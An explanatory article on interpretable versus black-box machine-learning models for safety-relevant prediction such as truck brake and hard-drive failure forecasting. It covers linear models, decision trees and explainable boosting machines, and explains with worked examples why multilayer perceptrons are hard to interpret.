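# Glass-box and black-box models in safety-relevant prediction, and why multilayer perceptrons are hard to interpret

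## What are glass-box and black-box models, and what is a multilayer perceptron?

A machine-learning model predicts an outcome from measurements, using a rule that a computer has fitted to past cases. If a person can read the rule and see how each measurement contributed to the prediction, the model is a glass box. It is a black box if the owner keeps the rule secret or the rule is too complicated to follow. The multilayer perceptron, one of the oldest and simplest kinds of neural network, usually counts as a black box. The distinction matters most for safety-relevant predictions, meaning those where an error can contribute to an injury or the loss of a protective function such as braking.

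### A warning about an air-brake supply

In heavy trucks, a compressor supplies compressed air to the brakes and the suspension, and a failure of this air pressure system normally leaves the truck stranded on the road. Farea, Mumcuoglu and colleagues, in *Prediction of Failures in Air Pressure System*, tried to predict such failures on 107 Ford trucks in Turkey and Europe. Thirty of the trucks had suffered a failure, and the researchers used the last 30 days of data before it. The other 77 had clean maintenance records. The data contained nine signals, including the pressure in each service-brake circuit, whether the compressor was on, the position of the brake pedal and the engine speed.

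The researchers condensed the signals into 11 figures for each 20-minute window. They then trained a transformer (a neural network that processes a whole sequence of data points at once) to reproduce the data of healthy trucks. They classed a truck as faulty if the network reproduced its data badly. They flagged 36 trucks this way, of which 25 were about to fail and 11 were healthy, and missed five failing trucks.

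Those results probably overstate how well the method works. Farea and colleagues picked the alarm threshold that gave the best balance of false alarms and misses, apparently on the same 107 trucks, and the network had trained on 70% of the healthy data. More than a quarter of the trucks were also about to fail, a higher share than any operator would expect in a working fleet. In a fleet of 1,000 trucks with ten about to fail, the same error rates would produce about eight correct warnings and about 141 false ones.

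Suppose a warning arrives for one truck. To decide whether to take the truck off the road or overrule the warning, the engineer needs to know which readings raised the score. Low pressure in one brake circuit could come from a bad valve or a bad sensor. A compressor that switches on too often might be making up for a leak, or the truck might have spent the day in stop-start traffic. The engineer also needs to know what the model leaves out. If the workshop replaced the compressor last week and the model has no input for repairs, the engineer has a reason to doubt the warning.

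The network's output helps little with any of this, because it is a single number per truck, the median of its reconstruction errors. Farea and colleagues call their model a black box and suggest adding explanation methods in future work. *Detecting APS failures using LSTM-AE and anomaly transformer* (Mumcuoğlu, Farea and colleagues, 2024), a related study of the same kind of failure, combined two neural-network detectors with analysis by human experts.

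### Glass boxes, black boxes and explanations

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) uses "glassbox" for models designed to be readable. Its examples are linear models, lists of if-then rules and generalized additive models, which add up one learned curve per input. It also introduces software for the explainable boosting machine, a newer kind of generalized additive model. Glass-box models are also called "white-box" or "interpretable" models. They are usually readable because the designer has restricted their form, for instance by allowing only a few inputs, requiring that the inputs' contributions add up, or requiring that the predicted risk never fall as a certain input rises. For the truck, a glass-box model might be a rule that warns if the lowest pressure in circuit 1 is under a stated value and the compressor runs more than a stated share of the time. An engineer can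 check both conditions on the vehicle and dispute either limit.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary. Its score ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges have to weigh that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. In an example closer to physical safety, Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model during the California wildfires of 2018, according to *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019).

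When a model is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, a contract, a court or a regulator can oblige the owner to publish it, and it may then turn out to be quite simple. Disclosure does not help with entanglement. The engineers who trained the truck network could print out every one of its parameters and still be unable to say why it flagged a particular vehicle. Moreira, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models*, cover both situations by defining a black box as a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but not understandable. In maintenance, entanglement is the harder problem, because a company that trains its own model already has access to its internals.

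Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how the model itself gets from inputs to a prediction. In machine learning, an explanation most often means an account of a prediction that a separate method produces after training. SHAP and LIME are widely used post-hoc methods of this kind. Cummins, Sommers and colleagues (2024) report in *Explainable Predictive Maintenance*, a survey of the field, that some researchers treat interpretability and explainability as synonyms and others treat one as part of the other. They themselves use "explainability" for methods that address a model's output and "interpretability" for models that are understandable in themselves. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and build interpretable models instead.

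### Three senses of transparency

Many papers call a model interpretable without defining the term. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, criticised this and distinguished three possible meanings of "transparent".

The strictest is *simulatability*, which requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation up to the prediction in reasonable time. A rule with three conditions easily meets this standard, but a linear model with 2,000 inputs does not, even though it uses only multiplication and addition. Decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, are harder to classify. The whole tree may be enormous while the path of any one case through it is short, so a person might be able to check a single prediction by hand without understanding the model as a whole.

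*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation makes intuitive sense on its own. For example, a branch of a medical decision tree might represent all patients with blood pressure above a certain value. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is therefore not decomposable, however simple its arithmetic. Lipton adds that a weight can look meaningful but change with the model's other inputs. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

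*Algorithmic transparency* is about the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on new data. This would reassure an operator who plans to refit the model every year. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep neural networks.

A model can be transparent in one of these senses and opaque in another. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule systems and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. The label "glass box" therefore applies strictly to a particular fitted model of a particular size, and only loosely to a whole family of models. Rudin likewise describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the variables act jointly to models with one light restriction on their form.

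Readability also depends on the reader. *Teaching Responsible Data Science* (2019) calls it essential to specify the audience and the purpose. A data scientist may be content with an explanation in terms of weights and hidden layers, but a mechanic would not understand those terms. Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai (2020), in *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations*, call such an account a quasi-explanation. They also distinguish between a model that an expert can understand and apply and one that the expert also accepts because it fits what is known about the subject. For example, a mechanic might understand a rule that ties brake failure to engine hours but see no physical reason for it.

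Kovalerchuk and colleagues also describe a way to measure a model's comprehensibility, taken from work by Muggleton and others. People study the model briefly, then classify new cases from memory. Their average accuracy is the model's comprehensibility score for that group. The same model should therefore score differently with mechanics than with statisticians.

### From the perceptron to the multilayer perceptron

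A single perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

y = f(x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ + b)

In the classic version, f is a step function that gives 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. The perceptron has no hidden layer, so each input affects the output through a single weight. A perceptron that took the 11 summary figures from the Ford trucks would have 12 parameters. The sign of each weight would show whether a higher value of that figure counts for or against a warning.

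A multilayer perceptron (MLP) has one or more layers of such units between the inputs and the output. If h(0) stands for the row of inputs, each later layer follows from the layer before it:

h(i) = f(h(i−1)W(i) + b(i))

W(i) is a table of weights with one column for each unit in layer i, b(i) holds one bias per unit, and f acts on each resulting sum separately. The last layer gives the prediction, and the designer usually chooses its f to suit the quantity being predicted. For a probability of failure, f might be an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, while a number of days needs no function.

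The layers between the input and output layers are called hidden layers because the data contain no values for them. In the brake example, people measured the brake pressure and recorded the failure, but nobody measured what value a hidden unit should have or gave that unit a meaning.

A common choice of f in hidden layers is ReLU, the function max(0, z), which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a unit might have a bias of −1 and two inputs scaled from 0 to 1: the share of time the compressor runs (weight 2) and the lowest brake pressure (weight −1). If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.3, the sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.3, and the unit outputs 0.3. If the compressor's share drops to 0.5, the sum is −0.3 and the unit outputs 0.

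Without such a nonlinear function, the extra layers would add nothing. Two linear layers give (xW(1) + b(1))W(2) + b(2), which multiplies out to xW(1)W(2) + b(1)W(2) + b(2). This is a single linear layer, with W(1)W(2) as its table of weights and b(1)W(2) + b(2) as its row of biases.

The number of parameters in an MLP grows quickly with its size. An MLP with the 11 truck figures as inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and one output has 384 + 528 + 17 = 929 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Transformers like the one in the truck study contain small MLPs, alongside parts that relate different moments in the sequence to each other.

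Training starts with random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's predictions are from the known outcomes. An algorithm then calculates how the loss would change with each weight and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats these steps over the data many times.

### Predictive maintenance and its two kinds of error

A fleet operator can run a part until it breaks and then repair it. This uses the part's whole life, but the breakdown can happen at any time and place. Replacing parts at fixed intervals of time or distance avoids many breakdowns but discards parts that would have lasted longer. In predictive maintenance, a model forecasts failures from sensor data, and the operator schedules repairs based on the forecast. *Prediction of Failures in the Air Pressure System of Scania Trucks* (2016) reports that such a forecast improved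 on the naive policies of checking every truck and of checking trucks only after they failed.

Cummins and colleagues divide predictive maintenance into anomaly detection (is there a fault?), diagnosis (what is causing it?) and prognosis (how long until failure?). Prognosis usually predicts remaining useful life (RUL), the time or number of operating cycles left before a component fails. A pump that will fail at cycle 200 has an RUL of 50 at cycle 150. Some methods build in knowledge of how parts age. For example, in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) assume that wear on a truck component never decreases over time.

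Researchers commonly score RUL forecasts by root mean square error (RMSE). They square each error, average the squares and take the root:

RMSE = √(((p₁ − a₁)² + … + (pₙ − aₙ)²) / n)

where p is the predicted and a the actual value. The result is in the units of the forecast, such as cycles. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. Four forecasts that are each 10 cycles out have an RMSE of 10, and so do three perfect forecasts and one that is 20 cycles out, although the average error in the second set is only 5. RMSE takes no account of direction, however. A forecast 20 cycles too short sends a sound part to the workshop, while a forecast 20 cycles too long can let the part fail on the road, and both add the same amount to the score.

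For yes-or-no warnings, the corresponding errors are false alarms, which are warnings about sound components, and missed failures. Changing the alarm threshold makes one error less common and the other more common. *From PREVENTion to REACTion* (2025) describes tests on a ship's compressed-air system with thresholds from 1.5 to 10.5. Thresholds between 7.5 and 9 gave a good balance, but the results were quite sensitive to the choice, and a badly chosen threshold could cause too many false alarms.

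The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm leads to an inspection and perhaps a needless new part. A missed failure can require a recovery truck, lose a delivery and, if the part serves the brakes, possibly lead to an accident. *SCANIA Component X Dataset* (2024) lists costs that the company's experts proposed for prediction errors on one truck component, using five classes ordered by how close the component is to failure. Predicting the most urgent class for a component in no danger costs 10 units, while predicting no danger for a component in the most urgent class costs 500.

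If a correct prediction costs nothing extra, a warning is worthwhile at those two prices once the chance of failure exceeds 10 / (10 + 500), or about 2%. In the imagined fleet of 1,000 trucks, only about one warning in 18 (6%) was correct, so acting on all of them would still save money at Scania's prices. Scania's figures are the company's own cost estimates for a different component on a different make of truck, and they don't include a separate cost for injuries.

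## How does a person read a glass-box prediction?

To read a glass-box prediction, a person looks at the list of weights in a linear model, the path of yes-or-no questions in a decision tree, or the set of curves in an additive model. If the model is small enough, an engineer can redo the calculation behind the prediction by hand, but may still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

### Linear models

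A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the products to a constant. Suppose a model forecasts the remaining useful life (RUL) of a pump as 300 cycles, minus 2 for each degree Celsius of temperature and minus 10 for each millimetre per second of vibration. For a pump at 80 °C with a vibration of 5 mm/s, the forecast is 300 − 160 − 50 = 90 cycles. An engineer can see that temperature took off 160 cycles and vibration 50, and that one more degree would take off another 2 cycles at any level of vibration.

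The weights are easy to misread on their own. Vibration has the larger weight here only because of the units. If the engineer recorded it in metres per second, its weight would become 10,000 and every forecast would stay the same. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe a model that separates two classes of object by length and physical weight. Physical weight looks like the more important input when length is measured in decimetres, but length does when it is measured in metres. They conclude that a weighted sum of unlike quantities is at best a quasi-explanation and suggest replacing it with a series of if-then rules in the original units.

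This conclusion seems too strong for a forecast in cycles. A weight multiplied by its input is a number of cycles, whatever units the input is measured in, so the engineer can compare those products. If the pumps in a plant differ by up to 40 degrees in temperature and 4 mm/s in vibration, temperature changes the forecast by up to 80 cycles and vibration by up to 40.

Correlated inputs cause more trouble. Suppose the pump has two vibration sensors that always give the same reading. Weights of −10 and 0, −5 and −5, or −15 and +5 would all produce identical forecasts. Someone reading the last pair would conclude that vibration at the second sensor prolongs the pump's life. No one can tell from the data which pair is right. If the sensors' readings differ slightly, noise in the data can determine which weights the model learns.

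### Decision trees

To read a prediction from a decision tree, a person starts at the top and answers one question at a time until they reach a leaf, which holds the prediction. Amram, Dunn and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Predictive Maintenance for Hard Drives*, built such trees from the records of Backblaze, a data storage company with over 130,000 drives. Every day Backblaze records each drive's sensor readings, known as SMART metrics, and whether the drive failed. The same metric can mean different things on different drives, so the researchers used a single drive model, which accounted for about 30% of the failures in early 2020. They also left out metrics that simply accumulate with age.

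Their first tree was an "optimal survival tree". A survival tree predicts the time until failure, and "optimal" means they built it using mathematical optimisation, whereas older methods choose each split greedily. They trained it on drives that failed between the start of 2019 and March 2020, using up to three years of readings from each drive.

The first question in this tree is whether the drive has replaced more than one bad sector (a damaged patch of the disk). Drives that have done so usually have less time left, and the later questions on that side concern the disk's start-up time and its read errors. The path to the worst leaf combines four signs of trouble:

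- the drive has replaced bad sectors
- more bad sectors are waiting for replacement
- the disk takes longer than normal to spin up
- the drive has had more uncorrectable errors than normal.

Most of the drives in this leaf failed within 50 days, and all failed within a year. In the best leaf, about half lasted another two years. A technician could check the four conditions on a drive in a few minutes. The survival times are probably too pessimistic for a drive picked at random, because every drive in the training data eventually failed.

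A tree can also show interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. Amram and colleagues fitted a second survival tree to 90 days of data, this time including drives that did not fail. Among drives with many replaced sectors, those with abnormal error counts were almost certain to fail within the 90 days, while those with normal error counts were much healthier. Earlier analyses by Backblaze and Google could not have found this interaction because they examined one metric at a time.

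The researchers trained a separate classification tree to warn of failures 30 days ahead, and raised an alarm whenever the predicted chance of failure exceeded 5%. The classification tree detected 54.7% of failing drives, with a false-alarm rate of 11.9%. The survival tree detected between 45% and 52%, depending on whether it predicted failures 30, 60 or 90 days ahead, with false-alarm rates of 9% to 13%.

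False alarms would far outnumber correct ones in a working fleet, as with the truck warnings. Backblaze reported that 1.71% of its drives failed per year. At that failure rate and the classification tree's error rates, 10,000 drives would produce about eight correct warnings a month and almost 1,200 false ones. The probabilities in the leaves would also be too high for such a fleet. Even the lowest, a 3% chance of failure within 30 days, is about 20 times the fleet average, so the study's data must have contained an unusually large share of failing drives.

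The study is also not an independent test. All four authors worked at the company Interpretable AI, and Dunn had helped develop the optimal-tree method. They say their trees keep high predictive performance, but they report no comparison with a black-box model on the same data.

Lipton points out that a person can follow one path through an enormous tree, but this holds only while the paths are short. Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe a tree in which a single branch may have 50 conditions, and they doubt that anybody could easily make sense of it. They suggest grouping conditions into broader terms, such as "large" or "light", which makes the branch easier to follow but less exact.

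### Additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) replaces each weight of a linear model with a curve, called a shape function. The effect of temperature can then be flat up to 70 °C and steep above it. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that can also include terms for pairs of inputs:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the expected outcome and β₀ is a baseline. Each fᵢ is the curve for one input, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that adds a further contribution for a pair of inputs. The link function g converts the outcome to a scale on which the contributions add up. A forecast in cycles needs no conversion, so g leaves it unchanged.

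The curves come from boosting, a procedure in which each of many small trees corrects some of the error left by the trees before it. The settings below are the current defaults listed in *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, InterpretML's documentation for EBMs that predict a number.

1. The software divides the range of each input into bins, up to 1,024 of them. As *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) explains, every shape function starts at zero.
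2. It fits a tree with only two leaves, using the first input alone, to the errors of the current model. Suppose that components above 80 °C last 40 cycles less than forecast on average, and cooler ones last 10 cycles more. The tree's two leaves are then −40 and +10.
3. It multiplies these values by a learning rate of 0.04 and adds the result to the curve for that input. The temperature curve goes down by 1.6 cycles above 80 °C and up by 0.4 below.
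4. It does the same with the second input, then the third, and so on in a round-robin. After the last input it returns to the first. This can continue for up to 25,000 rounds, but the software stops earlier if the error on held-out data no longer improves.
5. It repeats the whole process on 16 different samples of the data and averages the curves. The spread between the 16 versions gives the error bars.
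6. It then adds pairs. In a 2020 tutorial, Caruana (2020), one of the developers of the EBM, describes how the software freezes the single-input curves and calculates the errors that remain. A quick method called FAST ranks all possible pairs by how well they match those errors. The software fits surfaces for the best pairs by the same round-robin boosting.

The user can choose the number of pairs. The default is 0.9 times the number of inputs, which would be about ten of the 55 possible pairs for the 11 truck figures.

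Each tree uses only one input, so the software can add up all the trees for temperature into a single temperature curve. WV View's *Interpretable Machine Learning with Explainable Boosting Machine*, an online tutorial, points out that the software can then discard the trees. This leaves a lookup table for each input. The low learning rate is meant to stop the order of the inputs from mattering. The round-robin trains on each input in turn so that the model does not attribute the whole effect of correlated inputs to just one of them.

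Since February 2024, the software has by default mixed "greedy" steps into the round-robin. Each greedy step goes to whichever input currently helps most. InterpretML warns that this can change the curves, and users who want the older, pure round-robin have to switch the greedy steps off.

### Reading one forecast

Suppose an engineer has an EBM that forecasts the RUL of a component from temperature, vibration and pressure. The numbers are invented.

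| Term | Reading | Contribution (cycles) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 100 |
| Temperature | 95 °C | −30 |
| Vibration | 7 mm/s | −25 |
| Pressure | 6 bar | +5 |
| Temperature and vibration together | 95 °C and 7 mm/s | −8 |
| Forecast | | 42 |

The engineer looks up each reading on its curve and adds the results: 100 − 30 − 25 + 5 − 8 = 42 cycles. Temperature shortened the forecast most, followed by vibration. The pair term took off another 8 cycles because the component is both hot and vibrating. The model adds these same figures to make its prediction, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards. For this reason, *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes such explanations of individual predictions as exact.

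Suppose the engineer finds that the temperature sensor is faulty and that the component is actually at a normal temperature, where the curve is at zero. The engineer then has to correct both the temperature term and the pair term, because both depend on temperature. Adding back the 30 cycles from the temperature term gives 72, and if the pair term is also zero there, the corrected forecast is 80. With two or three pair terms per input, such corrections become awkward to do in one's head.

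A person can read the whole model in a similar way, because each curve can be drawn as a graph and each pair of inputs as a heat map. WV View reports that the software ranks inputs by the average size of their contributions over the training data, ignoring the sign.

For a yes-or-no prediction, the reader also has to convert the total into a probability. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), which applies EBMs to sideways movement of the ground, works through a case with contributions of −0.36, 0.13 and 0.25 and a baseline of zero. The printed total is −0.02, which would be a probability of 49.5%, but the terms add up to +0.02, or 50.5%. The error is tiny, but it puts the probability on the wrong side of 50%, and any reader can find it by redoing the addition.

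This total is the logarithm of the odds, so equal contributions do not change the probability by equal amounts. A contribution of +1 raises a 50% risk to 73%, but a 2% risk only to about 5%. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) notes that link functions and interactions affect how well a person can simulate a GAM.

### Curves that are hard to check

A person may be able to draw every part of a model and still be unable to judge it. WV View's EBM for Titanic passenger survival has only six inputs, but the software added ten pairs of inputs, so a reader has 16 graphs to inspect. Most of the pairs turned out to have little importance.

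Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the individual graphs are also often too irregular to read. In an EBM trained on Titanic data, the curves for age and fare rise and fall so unevenly that Koike found it difficult to see any trend. An engineer who expects wear to increase with temperature would not know how to interpret a curve with a dozen small reversals.

Koike's alternative, the bivariate additive model (BAM), is a sum of terms for pairs of inputs, where each term must be a single smooth hill or valley. Training selects the pairs and sets the position, height, width and tilt of each hill. A BAM that predicts survival on the Titanic has only three terms. For one passenger they are 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, which add up to about −1.92 with the baseline of −0.010. This corresponds to a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of the total comes from the second term, which is strongly negative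 for adults in third class. Koike could compare that pattern with what historians know about the sinking.

The simpler shapes reduce accuracy on some data. Koike compared 15-term BAMs with EBMs that include pairs on six datasets. The BAM's typical error was about 27% higher on California house prices and about 34% higher on bicycle rentals, but the two models were close on three yes-or-no tasks. None of the datasets came from maintenance. Koike also did not test whether people understand a BAM better than an EBM, so the case for BAMs rests on how the graphs look.

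Zhao and Welsch (2026), in *FlagGAM*, point out that plotting a flexible curve doesn't necessarily give a person a concise rule, such as "risk increases above this value". Their model instead builds each input's contribution from simple thresholds. On six classification datasets, it was slightly less accurate than an EBM without pairwise interactions.

An engineer might instead want to force an EBM curve to be sensible, for example by requiring that RUL never increase with temperature. InterpretML recommends doing this after training, because a model constrained during training may learn the same unwanted effect through a correlated input, where the temperature graph won't show it. The recommended method changes only the single-input curve, so the user also has to exclude any pair terms that include temperature, since these can still break the rule.

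The choice of pairs is unstable. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026) used FAST to choose eight pairs from 500 cases, then repeated the choice with 100 to 400 cases. Only 55% to 60% of the pairs were the same. They were promoting a rival method, and the samples were small, but many maintenance datasets also contain few failures. Charran (2023), in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance*, warns that EBMs can include spurious pairs, or pairs in which a single input dominates throughout. The engineer in the example should therefore check that the pair is chosen again when the model is refitted before reading much into the 8 cycles from temperature and vibration together.

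### Equally accurate models with different curves

Even a clear and stable curve may get its shape from the training method. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of GAM on ten datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The four best kinds differed by less than 0.2 percentage points on average, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one over another.

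Their curves differed much more. One dataset recorded whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. A GAM made of smooth curves (splines) showed a strong effect of race, while a greedy version of the EBM showed none. The spline model also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay, while a third kind of GAM, which favours flat curves, showed no effect of length of stay. All three models had AUCs between 74.2% and 74.5%.

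Correlated inputs explain part of this. The greedy EBM always improves the curve of the most useful input, so it may never improve the curve of a weaker input such as race, and correlated inputs absorb that input's effect. The ordinary round-robin EBM did show an effect of race. When Chang and colleagues removed race from that model, its overall error rose by only 0.1%. An input with a flat curve may therefore still be relevant, and the predictions may still depend on it indirectly.

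Spreading credit across correlated inputs can also mislead. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) describes an EBM for equipment in a dairy plant. The EBM predicted a label that marked whether overall vibration exceeded a threshold. Overall vibration was one of the inputs, and it alone was enough to predict the label. The model still gave substantial credit to vibration along one axis, because the vibration along each axis was strongly correlated with the total (0.94 to 0.98). An engineer who did not know how the label was made might have looked for a fault along that axis.

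Chang and colleagues also tested the methods on outcomes they had generated from fitted GAMs, so they knew the true curves. Each method did best when the true curves had the kind of shape it tends to produce. In the worst case across all the kinds of true curves, the EBM recovered them about as well as splines did, and less well than two other methods. The paper nonetheless recommends tree-based GAMs such as the EBM, partly because they use more of the inputs and can capture sudden jumps. Caruana is one of the paper's authors. The tests used the older, purely round-robin version of the EBM.

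Error bars show how much a curve varies across samples when the method stays the same, so they do not solve this problem. A different method might give another shape with equally narrow bars. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) say that measuring even the variation across samples normally takes heavy computation on many resampled datasets, which makes it hard to know which inputs matter. They propose a modified form of boosting with a theory for calculating this uncertainty directly.

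### Reading a model and finding a cause

Even if the engineer has read the model correctly and every reasonable training method gives the same curves, the curves still describe how the inputs are associated with the outcome in past data, and people's decisions shape those data.

In intensive care records, Chang and colleagues found that an EBM's curve for the risk of death dips when systolic blood pressure passes 175, 200 and 225. They think doctors treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, which lowers the risk. If so, the dips would help predict deaths under current care, but they would not mean that raising a patient's blood pressure from 199 to 201 would help. Some of the dips may not be real, because the tree-based models still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175 when the researchers generated outcomes from a smooth curve.

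The same intensive-care model showed a sharp drop in risk at exactly 332 on a measure of lung function. Doctors often do not take this measurement in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. The drop came from the missing measurements rather than from lung function. The readable curve exposed this quirk of the data, which a person could investigate.

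Maintenance records have similar quirks. Backblaze counts a drive as failed when staff remove it, and they remove some working drives because the count of uncorrectable errors has risen above zero. This count is also one of the most important inputs in Amram and colleagues' short-term trees. The trees therefore partly predict Backblaze's removal policy, and the data do not show how long the working drives would have lasted if they had not been removed.

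Thresholds need the same caution. In data on liver disease, Zhao and Welsch's model selected a bilirubin level of 5.94 as a sign of advanced disease, although the normal range ends at 1.2. The selected level was so high because the model searched for a group of patients with an unusually high rate of advanced disease, not for the point at which the liver begins to fail. Zhao and Welsch state that such cut-offs are not causal or diagnostic.

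In the RUL example, the model attributes 30 cycles to temperature, but cooling the component might not add 30 cycles to its life. The heat may be wearing out a seal, in which case cooling could help. Or friction in a worn bearing may be causing the heat, in which case a fan would lower the reading and raise the forecast while the bearing continued to fail. Both explanations fit the same curve, so the engineer would have to inspect the bearing.

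## Why can a multilayer perceptron not be read the same way?

An engineer who has the weights of an MLP can redo its arithmetic by hand, just as with a linear model or an EBM. But even in a network with two hidden units, the engineer can't look up one input and find its contribution to the forecast.

### Two networks for one alarm

Suppose two sensors on a machine both detect whether the same valve is open. Each gives a flag of 1 for open and 0 for closed. If the flags differ, one of the sensors is probably faulty, so an alarm should sound when exactly one flag is on. Logicians call this rule exclusive-or, or XOR. Two small networks follow it, each with two hidden ReLU units:

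A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

B = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

An output of 1 sounds the alarm and an output of 0 does not.

| x₁ | x₂ | Hidden units in A | Output of A | Hidden units in B | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 and 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Both networks are small enough for a person to understand. In A, the first unit counts the flags that are on, and the second cancels the alarm when both are on. B computes the size of the difference between the flags. Both networks would pass Lipton's strictest test of transparency, since anyone can work through the whole calculation in a minute, but they have all the properties that make larger networks hard to read.

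### Effects that depend on the other inputs

In the linear pump model, each extra degree took 2 cycles off the forecast. Network A has no single figure like this for x₁. Suppose the sensors can also give values between 0 and 1, for a partly open valve. While x₁ + x₂ is between 0 and 1, only the first hidden unit is active, and raising x₁ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1. Once x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1, the second unit is active too. The two output weights, 1 and −2, then add up to −1, so the same step lowers the output by 0.1.

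An EBM's curve can also rise and then fall, but it turns at the same reading in every case. In A, the effect of x₁ turns at 1 − x₂, so the turning point depends on the other sensor's reading, and no single curve for x₁ can show this.

A multilayer perceptron cannot be read the same way because contributions do not add up through a ReLU. Suppose one input adds 2 to a unit's sum and another subtracts 1. The unit outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. Applying ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2 + 0 = 2. The unit's output therefore does not divide into one part for each input.

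The same problem affects the output of the whole network. When both flags in A are on, the output is 0. If the engineer starts with both flags off and switches x₁ on first, the output rises to 1, and switching x₂ on returns it to 0. In this order, x₁ contributes +1 and x₂ contributes −1. If the engineer switches x₂ on first, the contributions swap. Both orders give contributions that add up to the correct output, and the network provides no basis for choosing between them.

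Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) write in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* that MLPs are hard to interpret because of nonlinear functions, such as ReLU, that act on each unit separately. They say these functions obscure the relationship between weights, inputs and outputs, which is why interpretability researchers had treated MLPs as components they could not break down.

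### How many interactions there could be

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) defines a group of inputs as interacting if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. In the paper's example, x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), inputs 1 and 2 interact, and so do inputs 2, 3 and 4.

By this definition, the two flags interact, so a plain GAM cannot represent the alarm. Such a model has the form f(x₁, x₂) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), and whatever its curves are,

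f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

because each side equals 2b + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). The alarm needs 0 + 0 on the left and 1 + 1 on the right. If the four cases are equally common, the additive model with the smallest squared error outputs 0.5 every time. An alarm threshold does not help either. The two cases that need an alarm would both have to score above the threshold and the other two below it, but then the two sides could not be equal.

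One pair term solves the problem with a four-cell table that holds 1 where the flags differ and 0 where they match. An engineer could also give a linear model the difference between the flags as an extra input, but would have to know in advance that the difference matters.

A model made of curves and pair terms cannot represent every function. Suppose an alarm should sound when an odd number of three flags is on. In any such model, the outputs for the four odd cases have the same total as the outputs for the four even cases. Every term leaves out at least one flag, and switching that flag turns an odd case into an even one without changing the term, so each term adds equally to both totals. The correct totals are 4 and 0, so the model cannot represent the alarm. A network with three hidden units can represent it. If s is the number of flags on, ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) gives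 0, 1, 0 and 1 for s = 0, 1, 2 and 3.

The odd-number alarm proves that a model limited to pairs can fail, but not that such models often fail in practice, since it is hard to think of a machine that needs this alarm. If three sensors monitored the same valve, the engineer would want a warning whenever they did not all agree, and a model limited to pairs can provide one. When one sensor disagrees with the other two, exactly two of the three pairs differ, so a model that adds 0.5 for each differing pair gives 1.

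The number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With 21 sensors, there are 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 non-empty combinations of inputs. An additive model with pairs has at most 231 terms (21 curves and 210 surfaces), and an EBM with default settings would use about 40 of them. In an ordinary MLP, every unit in the first hidden layer receives all 21 inputs, and Tsang and colleagues point out that even one such unit could imply an interaction for almost any combination of its inputs.

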